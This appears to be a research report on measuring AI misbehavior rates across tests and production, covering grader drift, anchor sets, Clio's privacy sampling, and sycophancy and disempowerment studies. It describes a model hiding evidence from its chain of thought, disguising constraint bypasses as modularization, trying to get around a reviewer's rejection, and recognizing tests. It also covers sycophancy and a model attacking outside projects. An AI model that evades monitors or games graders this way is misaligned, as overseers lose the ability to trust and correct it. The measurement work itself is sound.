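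Changes to preprocessing are harder to notice because the rubric and judge stay the same. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI warns of drift in production traffic and in its "internal processing and evaluation pipelines". It suspects that removing identifying details causes false flags for fabricated facts. If so, an update to the software that removes those details could suddenly raise or lower the measured rate of fabrication.

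Processing after grading can also change scores. HealthBench, a test of answers about health, tends to reward long answers, so OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length. GPT-5.1 leads GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1 before the adjustment and trails it by 50.9 to 57.7 afterwards, although the answers and their grades are the same. The adjustment is reasonable, but anyone who compared an adjusted score with an older unadjusted one could mistake its effect for a change in the model.

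### Changes in usage

Misbehavior rates in production can vary a lot while a single model is in use. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates for each kind of misbehavior within a deployment, then compared rates between successive deployments, dividing the larger rate by the smaller each time. The median ratio was higher within a deployment than between deployments. Above the 75th percentile, the ratios between deployments were higher, so the largest changes tended to come with a new model.

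Changes in usage are only one possible cause of the weekly variation. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments, which could have changed the model's behavior. Chance may also have contributed. The study sampled an average of about 14,000 GPT-5 conversations a week. If the weekly rates came from that sample, a behavior that occurs in 10 of every 100,000 turns would have produced only one or two flags in a typical week, and its measured rate could easily have doubled by luck.

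Even so, the result is a reason not to compare a laboratory rate with the rate from a single week of production traffic. Williams and colleagues expect seasons, world events, new applications and new third-party tools to change what people ask. They sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

A/B tests largely avoid this problem because both models serve users during the same weeks. Resampling avoids it by giving both models the same stored conversations. With either method, usage can still change after the comparison, so a model that looks better on August's conversations may have a higher rate in October.

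### A model that becomes harder to read

OpenAI reported when it released Astra in September 2026 that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI judged misalignment in the simulated coding tasks from the chain of thought, so a monitor that finds less evidence there will flag fewer cases even if the model misbehaves just as often.

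On those tasks, Astra had 34 severity 3 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Suppose the monitor raised no false alarms and its recall on Sol was 90%, so Sol misbehaved about 81 times. If its recall on Astra was 70%, Astra misbehaved about 49 times, which is 40% less often than Sol. Astra would be no better than Sol if recall on Astra was 42% or lower.

OpenAI's monitoring tests show how recall could fall without deliberate concealment. Astra tends to write shorter chains of thought, and more of them are empty or nearly empty. On impossible coding tasks, it often described a workaround as ordinary code modularization, while Sol more openly wrote that it was bypassing the constraint. Another test gave the models an instruction about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared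 with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

Lower recall probably doesn't explain the whole drop in flags. OpenAI tested what the models did after an automatic reviewer rejected a command. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the rejection in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Such attempts appear in the command log regardless of what the model writes in its reasoning. But the result covers a narrow situation and can't be used to estimate the monitor's recall on ordinary coding work.

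Comparing the two models with a monitor that reads only actions would give better evidence. In OpenAI's tests, such monitors did better on Astra than on Sol, although OpenAI doubted that all of the difference was meaningful. If an action-only monitor also flagged Astra half as often on the 54,218 tasks, less readable reasoning could not explain the drop. An action-only monitor would miss some subtle misbehavior, such as deliberately poor work that looks like honest mistakes.

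### Training against the classifier

Training a model to get good scores from a classifier can also lower the classifier's recall. The model learns to avoid whatever the classifier flags, which may be only part of the behavior developers want to remove.

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5. This makes it harder to interpret the similar drops in sycophancy in its offline test on fixed messages (64%) and its early A/B tests (69% and 75%).

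The agreement suggests that the improvement extended beyond the fixed messages to real conversations. Changes in usage are unlikely to explain the online result, because users in A/B tests talk to both models over the same period. But the offline figure is a score and the online figure is a prevalence, so the similar percentages don't show that the test predicts the size of a change in production.

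OpenAI doesn't specify in the card which grader produced the online figures, or whether the offline test used the grader from training, so the two measurements may not share a classifier. If they used different graders, their agreement is stronger evidence of a real improvement, because a model that had only learned one grader's weaknesses would be less likely to score well on another. If both used the training grader, they could agree because of a shared blind spot.

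Suppose 100 of 1,000 responses are sycophantic, half of them blatantly and half subtly. The grader catches 90% of the blatant cases and 10% of the subtle ones, so it flags 50 responses. Training then removes 40 of the 50 blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. The grader now flags 14 responses, a drop of 72%, although sycophancy has fallen by only 40%, because the grader's recall has fallen from 50% to 23%. If tests and production both had this mix of cases before and after training, the number of flagged responses would fall by 72% in both.

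The developer can check for this by keeping one grader out of training, or by having people label responses from both models without knowing which model wrote them. The danger is greater when the reward comes from a grader that reads the chain of thought, because the model may learn to keep misbehaving but leave the evidence out of its reasoning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra. It is still investigating why Astra became better at controlling its reasoning during training.

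### Anchor sets

An evaluator can detect changes in the classifier by keeping an anchor set, a fixed collection of transcripts that every version scores. If a new version scores them differently, changes in users' behavior or the monitored model cannot be the cause.

Li built an alarm on this principle, using human labels for the anchors. In simulated streams of assistant answers, the judge scored one of 200 anchors after every few ordinary items. If the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels changed, the alarm flagged the judge as the source of the drift. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on assistant answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. Li also ran 120 tests with the stricter prompt, half of which included a real decline in the product. The alarm detected the change in the judge in 110 of them.

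The alarm needs enough anchors to work. With 50 anchors, scored a quarter as often, Li's system wrongly attributed a large simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs. This happened because the falling scores on ordinary items set off an alarm before the anchors had provided enough evidence. Testing too often also causes errors. When Li ran an ordinary significance test after every new anchor score, 75% of runs in which nothing had changed produced a false alarm.

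When misbehavior is rare, a random anchor set may contain no examples of it. At a flagged rate of 0.20%, a random set of 200 transcripts would include a flagged one less than half the time. The evaluator should include many more flagged and borderline transcripts than a random sample would, then weight them by how common they are in production. The set should also include some ordinary transcripts, since a new judge may wrongly flag transcripts that the old one did not flag.

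### Linking the old series to the new one

Suppose a classifier flags 0.20% of January's production transcripts. The developer then installs a new version, which flags 0.36% of June's transcripts and, when rerun on January's, flags 0.30%. Measured with the new version in both months, the rate rose 1.2-fold (0.36/0.30). The change of classifier accounts for the remaining factor of 1.5 in the apparent 1.8-fold rise (0.36/0.20).

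This comparison assumes that the new classifier has the same recall and false-positive rate on January's transcripts as on June's. That assumption is probably false if a new model was introduced in the spring and its transcripts are harder to classify, and rescoring January's transcripts won't reveal the problem.

The sample also has to be large. With 100,000 transcripts from each month, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about 1.03-fold to 1.40-fold. With 10,000 from each month, it runs from about 0.74-fold to 1.95-fold, so the evaluator couldn't tell whether the rate had risen.

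An evaluator might instead want to continue the old series by dividing June's rate by 1.5, which gives 0.24%. This requires a further assumption, that the ratio between the two versions is the same in both months. If each version's recall *s* and false-positive rate *f* stay constant, their flagged rates are related by

*q*(new) = *a* + *b*·*q*(old)

where *b* = (*s*(new) − *f*(new))/(*s*(old) − *f*(old)) and *a* = *f*(new) − *b*·*f*(old). Dividing by 1.5 assumes that *a* is zero. Suppose instead that the new version catches the same cases as the old one and adds false alarms on 0.10% of transcripts. Then *b* is about 1, June's rate on the old scale is 0.26%, and the rise is 1.3-fold. January's transcripts alone fit both possibilities. To distinguish them, both versions could score a second set of transcripts with a clearly different prevalence, as long as their error rates are the same on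 that set.

Sometimes no formula of this kind works. According to Zhang and Yang, evaluators can calibrate a judge that has shifted all its scores, but they have to score the old items again if it ranks items differently. Zhang and Yang recommend not using a judge that can no longer tell good items from bad ones. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, but scored strong ones 0.43 higher. A conversion based on weak proposals would change the scores of strong ones in the wrong direction.

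Even a useful conversion can leave many errors. When Zhang and Yang replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 as the judge, the two models' scores fell on opposite sides of a cutoff for 12.5% of 48 anchor proposals and 33% of the larger pool. A conversion based on the anchors reduced the larger pool's share to 19%. If the developer still has the old transcripts, scoring them again is safer than converting the old rate.

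### Freezing or updating the classifier

A developer could avoid breaks in the series by never changing the classifier. This makes sense for comparisons over a few weeks, such as checking a pre-release forecast against the production rate after release. Over longer periods, a frozen classifier will miss behavior that nobody had thought of when the rubric was written, such as "calculator hacking", which became its own category after GPT-5.1.

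A frozen classifier's error rates can still change. For example, its recall can fall when a new model writes differently from earlier ones. Evaluators who use a judge on a hosted platform may be unable to freeze it, because the weights or serving software behind a model's name can change. The judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* ran on such a platform. An outside evaluator can avoid this problem by using an open-weight judge and storing a copy.

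Updating the classifier can also make a model seem to improve over time even if its behavior hasn't changed. Developers are more likely to investigate a grader when a score looks bad, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.5's score for hateful content. If they fix the false alarms they find this way but rarely search for missed cases, each update will lower the measured rate. Developers could prevent this by searching equally hard for both kinds of error, or by scoring old models again after every update.

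Running both a frozen classifier and an updated one is probably best for most developers. The frozen classifier continues the series of measurements for known behaviors, while the updated one searches for new behaviors. Whenever the developer replaces the frozen classifier, the old and new versions score the same transcripts for a while. A new category starts its own series, which the developer can extend backward by applying the new rubric to stored transcripts.

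Human labels can also become outdated. People often revise their idea of what counts as misbehavior as they read more outputs, which is sometimes called criteria drift. Li points out that if the standard changes, a growing gap between the judge and the anchor labels no longer shows that the judge has drifted. He recommends refreshing the anchor labels periodically. The evaluator should keep the old labels beside the new ones so that readers can see how much of a change in the series came from the revised standard.

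## What privacy-preserving samples of real use include and leave out

To check a classifier on production traffic, someone has to read real conversations, many of which contain medical histories, business plans or family quarrels. Developers therefore limit which conversations enter a sample and who may see them. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a system called Clio that lets its analysts study conversations without reading them. OpenAI excludes several kinds of traffic from its counts. These restrictions protect users, but they affect which behavior a production rate covers and how well anyone can check that rate.

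### How Clio works

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that turns raw conversations into named groups:

1. **Sampling.** Clio takes a random sample of conversations or of Claude's answers. Sampling answers gives long conversations more weight, even though Clio then keeps only the latest sampled answer from each conversation.
2. **Extracting attributes.** A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answers a fixed question about each conversation, such as what the user asked for. It writes at most two sentences and has instructions to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
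3. **Clustering.** Clio converts each summary into an embedding and groups the summaries whose embeddings are close together.
4. **Minimum group sizes.** Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few different accounts.
5. **Summarizing.** Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 summaries from a group and 50 from just outside it, then writes a title and a short description. It also sorts the groups into broader categories.
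6. **Automated privacy check.** A model scores each description from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes groups whose descriptions contain private information.

Anthropic doesn't publish Clio's minimum group sizes. It also keeps the number of groups secret, because abusers could use that number to work out how much coordinated activity would go undetected. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how rare a pattern must be for Clio to miss it.

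In a test of the privacy protections, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of raw conversations, 1.5% of summaries and none of the group descriptions. Tamkin and colleagues report a sample of 5,000 conversations in the text but 25,000 in a table. The auditor was correct on 98% of 1,237 examples prepared to test it.

### How accurate the groups are

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio grouped them without being given the topics, then matched each group to one of the 20. It put 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute the drop partly to Claude's tendency to avoid such material, which probably also made the synthetic conversations worse. Some topics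 also overlapped, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

People also read 200 real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by Anthropic's safety tools. They judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate. Most errors involved long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the user's requests.

These results don't establish how well Clio detects rare misbehavior. The synthetic test measured whether Clio sorted conversations into the right topics, such as investing, when the average topic made up 5% of the data. Dangerous advice given to one user in 50,000 is much harder to detect, and the test included no comparable case.

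### Using Clio to find a classifier's mistakes

Tamkin and colleagues looked for errors in Anthropic's existing classifiers for harmful conversations. They took 500,000 random conversations from the autumn of 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. For each group of conversations, they compared the average rating with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

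Groups with many flags but low ratings pointed to false positives, including help with résumés, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Groups with high ratings but few flags pointed to missed cases. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text, which Anthropic's policy prohibits. They flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes.

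The 31% would be the classifiers' recall on that group only if every conversation in it broke the rules, and some of the role-play may have been harmless. The researchers treated Sonnet's ratings as ground truth for this comparison. On the 200 conversations that people read, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is good, but both automated systems could still make some of the same errors.

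Averages can also agree when the individual labels don't. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, two judges flagged deception at similar rates but mostly in different conversations. The comparison is therefore more useful for deciding where to look for errors than for measuring how many there are.

### Finding themes and measuring rates

Clio is mainly meant to discover patterns that nobody has defined in advance. For example, it found a network of automated accounts that used Claude to produce keywords for search-engine spam. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a classifier that judged each conversation separately would have had nothing to flag.

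The size of such a group is a poor estimate of how often a behavior occurs. Several groups can describe the same behavior, and about 3% of the conversations in an average group didn't clearly belong there. The groups also depend on the question Clio is used to answer about each conversation. If the question is what the user wanted, the summary of a conversation in which Claude invents train times will probably be about planning a trip.

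Measuring a rate requires a fixed definition and a yes-or-no answer for every conversation in the sample. Clio can also measure a rate, since one of its questions can serve as a classifier. The evaluator then counts the answers without using Clio's groups.

The difference matters most for rare behavior. Suppose a model does something harmful in 3 of every 100,000 conversations, so a sample of a million contains about 30 cases. If Clio's minimum group size were 50 (an invented figure), it would discard the group even if it had put all 30 cases together. More likely, the cases would be scattered among large groups about travel, taxes or homework, and no group's title would mention them. Clio's minimum number of accounts per group could also exclude them, since the 30 conversations might come from only ten people. The evaluator would need about 1.7 million conversations to expect 50 cases.

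A perfect classifier that labeled each conversation would count all 30, and the developer could publish the total without describing any of them. The 95% interval for the true rate would be about 2 to 4.3 per 100,000. But a real classifier's false alarms could easily outnumber the 30 true cases, and someone would have to read the flagged conversations to tell them apart.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace results to individual accounts. Those investigations can therefore include smaller patterns that would be missing from the results other employees see.

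### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) combines Clio with fixed classifiers to study how often conversations with Claude could lead people to form false beliefs, make judgments that aren't really theirs, or act against their values. The researchers call these reality distortion, value judgment distortion and action distortion. They mainly measure the potential for each, because a transcript rarely shows what a user truly values or does afterwards.

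The sample was 1,499,397 consumer conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5 first screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical work, which left 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the three kinds of distortion in each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also graded four conditions that might make distortion more likely, including the user's vulnerability and emotional attachment to the AI.

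About 1,140 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential for reality distortion. A conversation can reach this level if Claude confirms a delusion or presents fabricated information as fact. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was less common, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message Claude had written. They found these signs for reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and for action distortion in 0.018%. They consider these likely lower bounds, because people may never return to tell Claude about their regret.

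Two features of the study make its rates hard to compare with a laboratory rate. First, the conversations came from several models (62% Claude Sonnet 4.5, 22% Haiku 4.5 and 13% Opus 4.5), while a laboratory test normally measures one model at a time. Second, the definitions depend on what users do. Severe action distortion potential, for instance, means that the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life, which a test that grades one answer to a prepared prompt can't measure.

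The study includes a laboratory experiment with 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Opus 4.5 classified whether each answer supported disempowerment. This appears to be a different classifier from the one that grades whole conversations on four levels, so its results can't be compared directly with the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues also found this classifier noisy, as it sometimes gave different labels to answers with no apparent difference.

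The researchers applied the original classifiers to a second set of more than 500,000 real conversations, from late 2024 to late 2025, in which users had clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over that period. Part of the rise could come from changes in who gives feedback or how freely people disclose their problems, and they don't attribute it to any particular model.

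### How people checked the disempowerment classifiers

For the human check, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus 4.5 chose the same level in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is lenient for this purpose because a classifier that rates a moderate case as severe is still within one level, yet the error inflates the severe rate.

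The 50 conversations came from feedback data, which users had shared with Anthropic by clicking a button. The researchers included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe. This gave them enough serious cases to examine, but 50 conversations are far too few to measure a false-positive rate of a few hundredths of a percent.

The researchers tested the screening step on 5,000 other feedback conversations. It removed 11.7% of those in which the full classifier found moderate or severe potential for distortion. If it removes the same share of such cases from ordinary conversations, the full classifier would have found about 13% more of them without screening. But the screener kept 21.6% of the feedback conversations and only 7.35% of the ordinary ones, so the two populations clearly differ, and the share of cases removed could differ too.

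### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers sycophancy. The company started with a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept only unique users, which left about 639,000 conversations. A classifier picked out 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Another classifier judged whether Claude was sycophantic, based on whether it pushed back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved and spoke frankly.

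It found sycophantic behavior in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships were a much more common subject than spirituality and, judging from the figures, accounted for about a third of the sycophantic conversations.

The sample includes each user only once, so someone who asks Claude about a failing marriage every night counts no more than someone who asks once about a job offer. If frequent users receive more flattery, the rate across all guidance conversations would be higher than the sample's 9%.

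The automated graders used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic refined their prompts and had people verify a small subset of results, again using conversations that users had shared through the feedback button. The post doesn't include the graders' error rates, so readers can't correct the 9% for false alarms and misses.

Anthropic also tested new models on real guidance conversations, taken from the feedback data, in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic. It gave a new model part of each conversation, presented the earlier answers as the model's own, and graded the next answer. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

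This comes close to running one classifier on production and replayed conversations, but Anthropic doesn't say in the post whether the same grader produced both sets of results. Even if it did, the levels of the two rates would not be comparable. The replayed conversations were chosen because an earlier model had failed in them, and the flattery they already contain makes a frank answer harder. The production figure is also a share of whole conversations, while the replay test grades a single new answer.

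Tests built from old failures can also miss new ones. Suppose an old model is sycophantic in 9% of conversations. Its successor corrects half of those but becomes sycophantic in 5% of the other 91%. Its overall rate is 4.5% + 4.55%, about the same as before. A test that replayed only the old failures would show sycophancy falling by half. A random sample of conversations would include both old and new failures.

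### The traffic that is missing

Each of these samples covers only part of what people do with the models. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and they note that their rates best represent this filtered traffic.

| Study | Sample | Traffic left out |
|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues, general usage | 1 million conversations from one week of October 2024 | Team, Enterprise and API customers, and accounts with agreements that Anthropic won't retain their data |
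| Sharma and colleagues, main sample | About 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 | Traffic outside consumer Claude.ai |
| Anthropic, personal guidance | About 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026 | Traffic outside Claude.ai, and repeat conversations by the same user |
| Williams and colleagues | About 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 | Users who don't allow their data to be used for model improvement, Temporary Chats, employees, Enterprise, API, Codex and conversations with file attachments |

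Some of OpenAI's exclusions could easily affect the rate of misbehavior found in the sample. They remove Temporary Chats, which people may use for their most sensitive questions because these chats don't appear in their history. They also remove conversations with attachments, where the model could misreport a contract, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can delete files or claim that a failing test has passed. The filtered sample would therefore contain little or no traffic comparable to an evaluation of any of these situations.

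The size of the resulting error depends on how much traffic is missing and how differently the model behaves there. If a share *e* of traffic is excluded and the behavior is *k* times as common there as in the sample, then

true rate = measured rate × [(1 − *e*) + *e*·*k*]

Suppose 30% of traffic is excluded from the sample, and the model misbehaves five times as often there as in the rest. The true rate would then be 0.7 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2 times the measured rate, so a measured rate of 10 per 100,000 would correspond to a true rate of 22 per 100,000. About two thirds of the cases would be in the excluded traffic.

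Excluding some traffic can also make the measured rate too high. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but less than 1% of those about software development. If business and API customers mostly write code, a sample of only consumer chats overstates the rate across all of Claude's use. If the sample excluded 30% of traffic and the behavior were a fifth as common in that traffic as in the sample, the true rate would be 24% lower than the measured one.

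A larger sample doesn't help, because it contains no information about *k*. If the measured rate is 10 per 100,000 and the evaluator knows nothing about the missing 30%, the true rate could be anywhere from 7 to about 30,000 per 100,000. The upper end is implausible for most behaviors, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the sample.

Comparisons between models are safer if *e* and *k* stay the same, because the factor cancels. But a new model may improve only on the sampled traffic. In the first example, if a new model halves the measured rate but behaves as before in the excluded traffic, the true rate falls by only 16%, from 22 to 18.5 per 100,000.

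A developer could reduce the uncertainty by running the same classifier automatically on some of the excluded traffic, where its agreements with users allow this, and reporting only the total. Otherwise, it can limit the laboratory test to the kinds of conversation that the sample includes. The two rates would then come from more similar situations, but the rest of the product would go unmeasured.

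### Checking a classifier without reading the conversations

In the disempowerment study, no person reviewed the raw conversations in the main sample. The roughly 1,140 flags for severe reality distortion potential are therefore unverified, and a false-positive rate of 0.04% would make more than half of them wrong.

Sharma and colleagues checked only a handful of positive examples for their classifiers of actual harm. They reasoned that a classifier prone to false alarms would have produced many more flags across a large dataset. That limits how high the false-positive rate can be, but it doesn't establish precision when flags are this rare.

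Researchers can find some classifier errors without reading any conversations. One of the study's classifiers looked for users who treat the AI as an authority. Clio grouped the flagged conversations and described each group, and the descriptions showed that many users had done the reverse and demanded that Claude call them "Master". Such reversed relationships were the second most common type among 539 conversations. The classifier was making a systematic mistake, which the researchers could correct in the rubric.

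This works when many errors share a theme. Errors scattered across unrelated subjects would rarely form a recognizable group, and any group below the minimum size would disappear. The researchers also found that group descriptions sometimes misrepresented the conversations they summarized.

An evaluator can also run two judges on the same private conversations and publish only how many conversations each judge flagged and how many both flagged. Readers could then tell whether similar totals come from different conversations, but they couldn't detect mistakes that both judges make.

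Synthetic transcripts with known answers can test more of the system. If an evaluator mixes 500 invented cases into a batch of production conversations, the share of them that are flagged measures recall for the whole process, including the screener and the preprocessing. A fault like the one in Lumivate's gate, which did not use its judge's findings, would show up at once. But invented cases may be more blatant than real ones, so the measured recall could be too high.

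Public chat collections and conversations that users have shared are more realistic, but the people in them may not resemble other users. De-identification makes it safer to let people read ordinary traffic, although OpenAI suspects it causes some false flags.

A limited amount of authorized reading could give a useful estimate of the classifier's precision. Anthropic's staff read 200 conversations to validate Clio, half of them chosen at random. If they read a random 200 of the 1,140 severe flags, they could estimate precision to within about six percentage points. Estimating recall would be far more intrusive. If all the flags were correct and recall were 90%, reviewers would have to read about 12,000 unflagged conversations to find one missed case.

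## How different conversations produce different rates under the same graders

Even when an evaluator uses one classifier, knows its errors and draws a fair sample of production traffic, the laboratory rate can be hundreds of times the production rate. The most likely reason is that test designers pick prompts that might make a model fail, while most people ask for recipes, code or help with an email.

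### Three factors in one rate

Suppose an evaluator sorts conversations into situations, such as ordinary requests and attempts to provoke abuse. Let *wᵢ* be the share of conversations in situation *i*, *pᵢ* the chance that the model misbehaves there, and *sᵢ* the chance that the grader flags the misbehavior. Leaving false alarms aside, the measured rate is

*q* = Σ *wᵢ*·*pᵢ*·*sᵢ*

False alarms add *wᵢ*·(1 − *pᵢ*)·*fᵢ* for each situation, where *fᵢ* is the false-positive rate there. At best, a shared classifier makes *s* and *f* the same in tests and in production. It doesn't change how common each situation is (*wᵢ*) or how the model behaves in it (*pᵢ*).

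The next table uses invented numbers for harassment. The model is the same in both settings and behaves identically in each situation.

| Situation | Share of production | Share of test | Chance of a harassing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 99% | 0% | 0.001% |
| Requests for jokes at someone's expense | 0.95% | 20% | 2% |
| Persistent attempts to provoke abuse | 0.05% | 80% | 25% |

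The true rate of harassing answers is 20.4% in the test and 0.032% in production, so the test rate is more than 600 times as high. A grader that catches 90% of them in both settings would lower both measured rates by a tenth and leave the ratio unchanged.

An evaluator who knows the production shares can reweight the test results, which epidemiologists call direct standardization. Multiplying the test's 2% and 25% by the production shares of those two situations and adding the results gives 0.0315%, very close to the true rate. The small difference comes from ordinary requests, which the test leaves out.

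Reweighting works only if the model behaves the same way in the test's version of a situation as in the real one, and small differences in wording can change its behavior a lot. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. OpenAI reports in the Astra card that the model took malicious actions, such as attacking outside open-source projects, in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. An evaluator who grouped both versions as "hard cyber tasks" could get any rate from 0.4% to 12% by changing the mix.

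### Hard prompts and ordinary traffic

OpenAI's test of difficult prompts uses conversations modeled on production cases that its earlier models handled badly. Williams and colleagues use the test as a baseline for their forecasts and list its failure rates beside the production rates for nine kinds of disallowed content. The table gives both rates for GPT-5.4 and the ratio between them.

| Category | Hard prompts failed | Flags per 100,000 production turns | Hard-prompt rate divided by production rate |
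|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The ratio of hard-prompt to production rates varies twentyfold among the seven categories with any failures, so a developer can't divide every hard-prompt rate by the same number to estimate the production rate. Dividing by harassment's ratio of 330 would predict about 51 flags per 100,000 turns for violence and about 20 for sexual content, but the actual rates were 13.7 and 110.2. The categories also rank differently, since violence has the second-highest failure rate on hard prompts but the fifth-highest rate in production.

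The ratio also varies between models. For hate, it was about 1,030 for GPT-5 and 120 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 failed far fewer of the hard prompts than GPT-5 (2.1% compared with 11.7%), but its production rate was over 50% higher (17.8 flags per 100,000 turns compared with 11.4). Perhaps OpenAI had trained the later model to handle the kinds of cases in the test, and people were provoking hateful answers in other ways.

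Sorting hard prompts by topic and reweighting them to match production traffic wouldn't produce a production rate, because selecting hard prompts raises the chance of misbehavior within each topic as well as the share of difficult topics. For example, two requests for an insulting poem may both belong under harassment, but if one is in the test because a model failed on it, a similar model is more likely to fail on it too.

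On extremism, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 all had a 0% failure rate on the hard prompts, which left no room for improvement. Their production rates were 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000. The 0.8 rate is based on only a few flags, so the fall from 2.0 may be chance, and some of the flags may be false alarms. But if the rise to 4.6 was real, a test that stayed at 0% could not have revealed it.

GPT-5.5 then scored 0.925 on the same category, according to its system card, so it failed 7.5% of the prompts. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the set. If OpenAI graded one answer per prompt, the smallest set that fits this score has 40 prompts, with three failures. With a set that small, a model could fail none of the prompts and still have a true failure rate of 7.5% on similar prompts.

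Violation rates in tests with simulated users can also move in the opposite direction from rates in production. In OpenAI's test of emotional reliance, the share of messages that broke its policy fell from 4.7% for GPT-5.2 to 1.5% for GPT-5.4. In production, the rate rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000 turns. The simulated users put pressure on the model over many turns, and GPT-5.4 evidently resists that pressure better. Most lonely people who write to ChatGPT aren't trying to make it break a policy, so the test results may have little to do with how it answers them.

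### Whether the graders were the same

Williams and colleagues don't show that the same graders produced both the hard-prompt rates and the production rates. They graded the production conversations themselves but took the hard-prompt rates from system cards. OpenAI describes the method for those rates in the GPT-5 card, but mentions only "LLM-based grading models" that check for unsafe output. Williams and colleagues write that they reused graders OpenAI had validated for its system cards, so the two sets are probably related. In the Astra card, OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not comparable because its policies, graders and datasets change.

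Differences between the graders couldn't plausibly explain most of the gap between the hard-prompt and production rates. Even if the production grader missed nine out of ten harassing answers and the hard-prompt grader missed none, the hard-prompt rate would still be 33 times the production rate. How the ratio changes from model to model is less certain, since a moderate difference between graders could account for part of those changes.

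Filters in ChatGPT don't explain the gap either. OpenAI estimated from resampled conversations that 0.047% of GPT-5.4's answers would violate the harassment policy without any other safeguards. The rate on hard prompts is still about 450 times as high.

### Transcripts that look like tests

A model may also behave differently in a test because it recognizes the test. To find out how often this could happen, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's transcripts from production, from resampled production conversations and from ordinary pre-release tests. They measured three things:

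- **Detection.** A separate GPT-5.2 call read the whole transcript and decided whether it came from production or from an evaluation.
- **Verbalized awareness.** A monitor checked whether the model's chain of thought stated that it was in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about oversight or grading. In a March 2026 post, OpenAI defines metagaming as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test.

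| Transcripts | Classed as an evaluation | Verbalized awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Resampled production | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100.00% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding test) | 100.00% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding test) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
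| AIME (mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (private question set) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in solution.py. Its errors on production traffic mostly involved students with assignments and people trying out the model.

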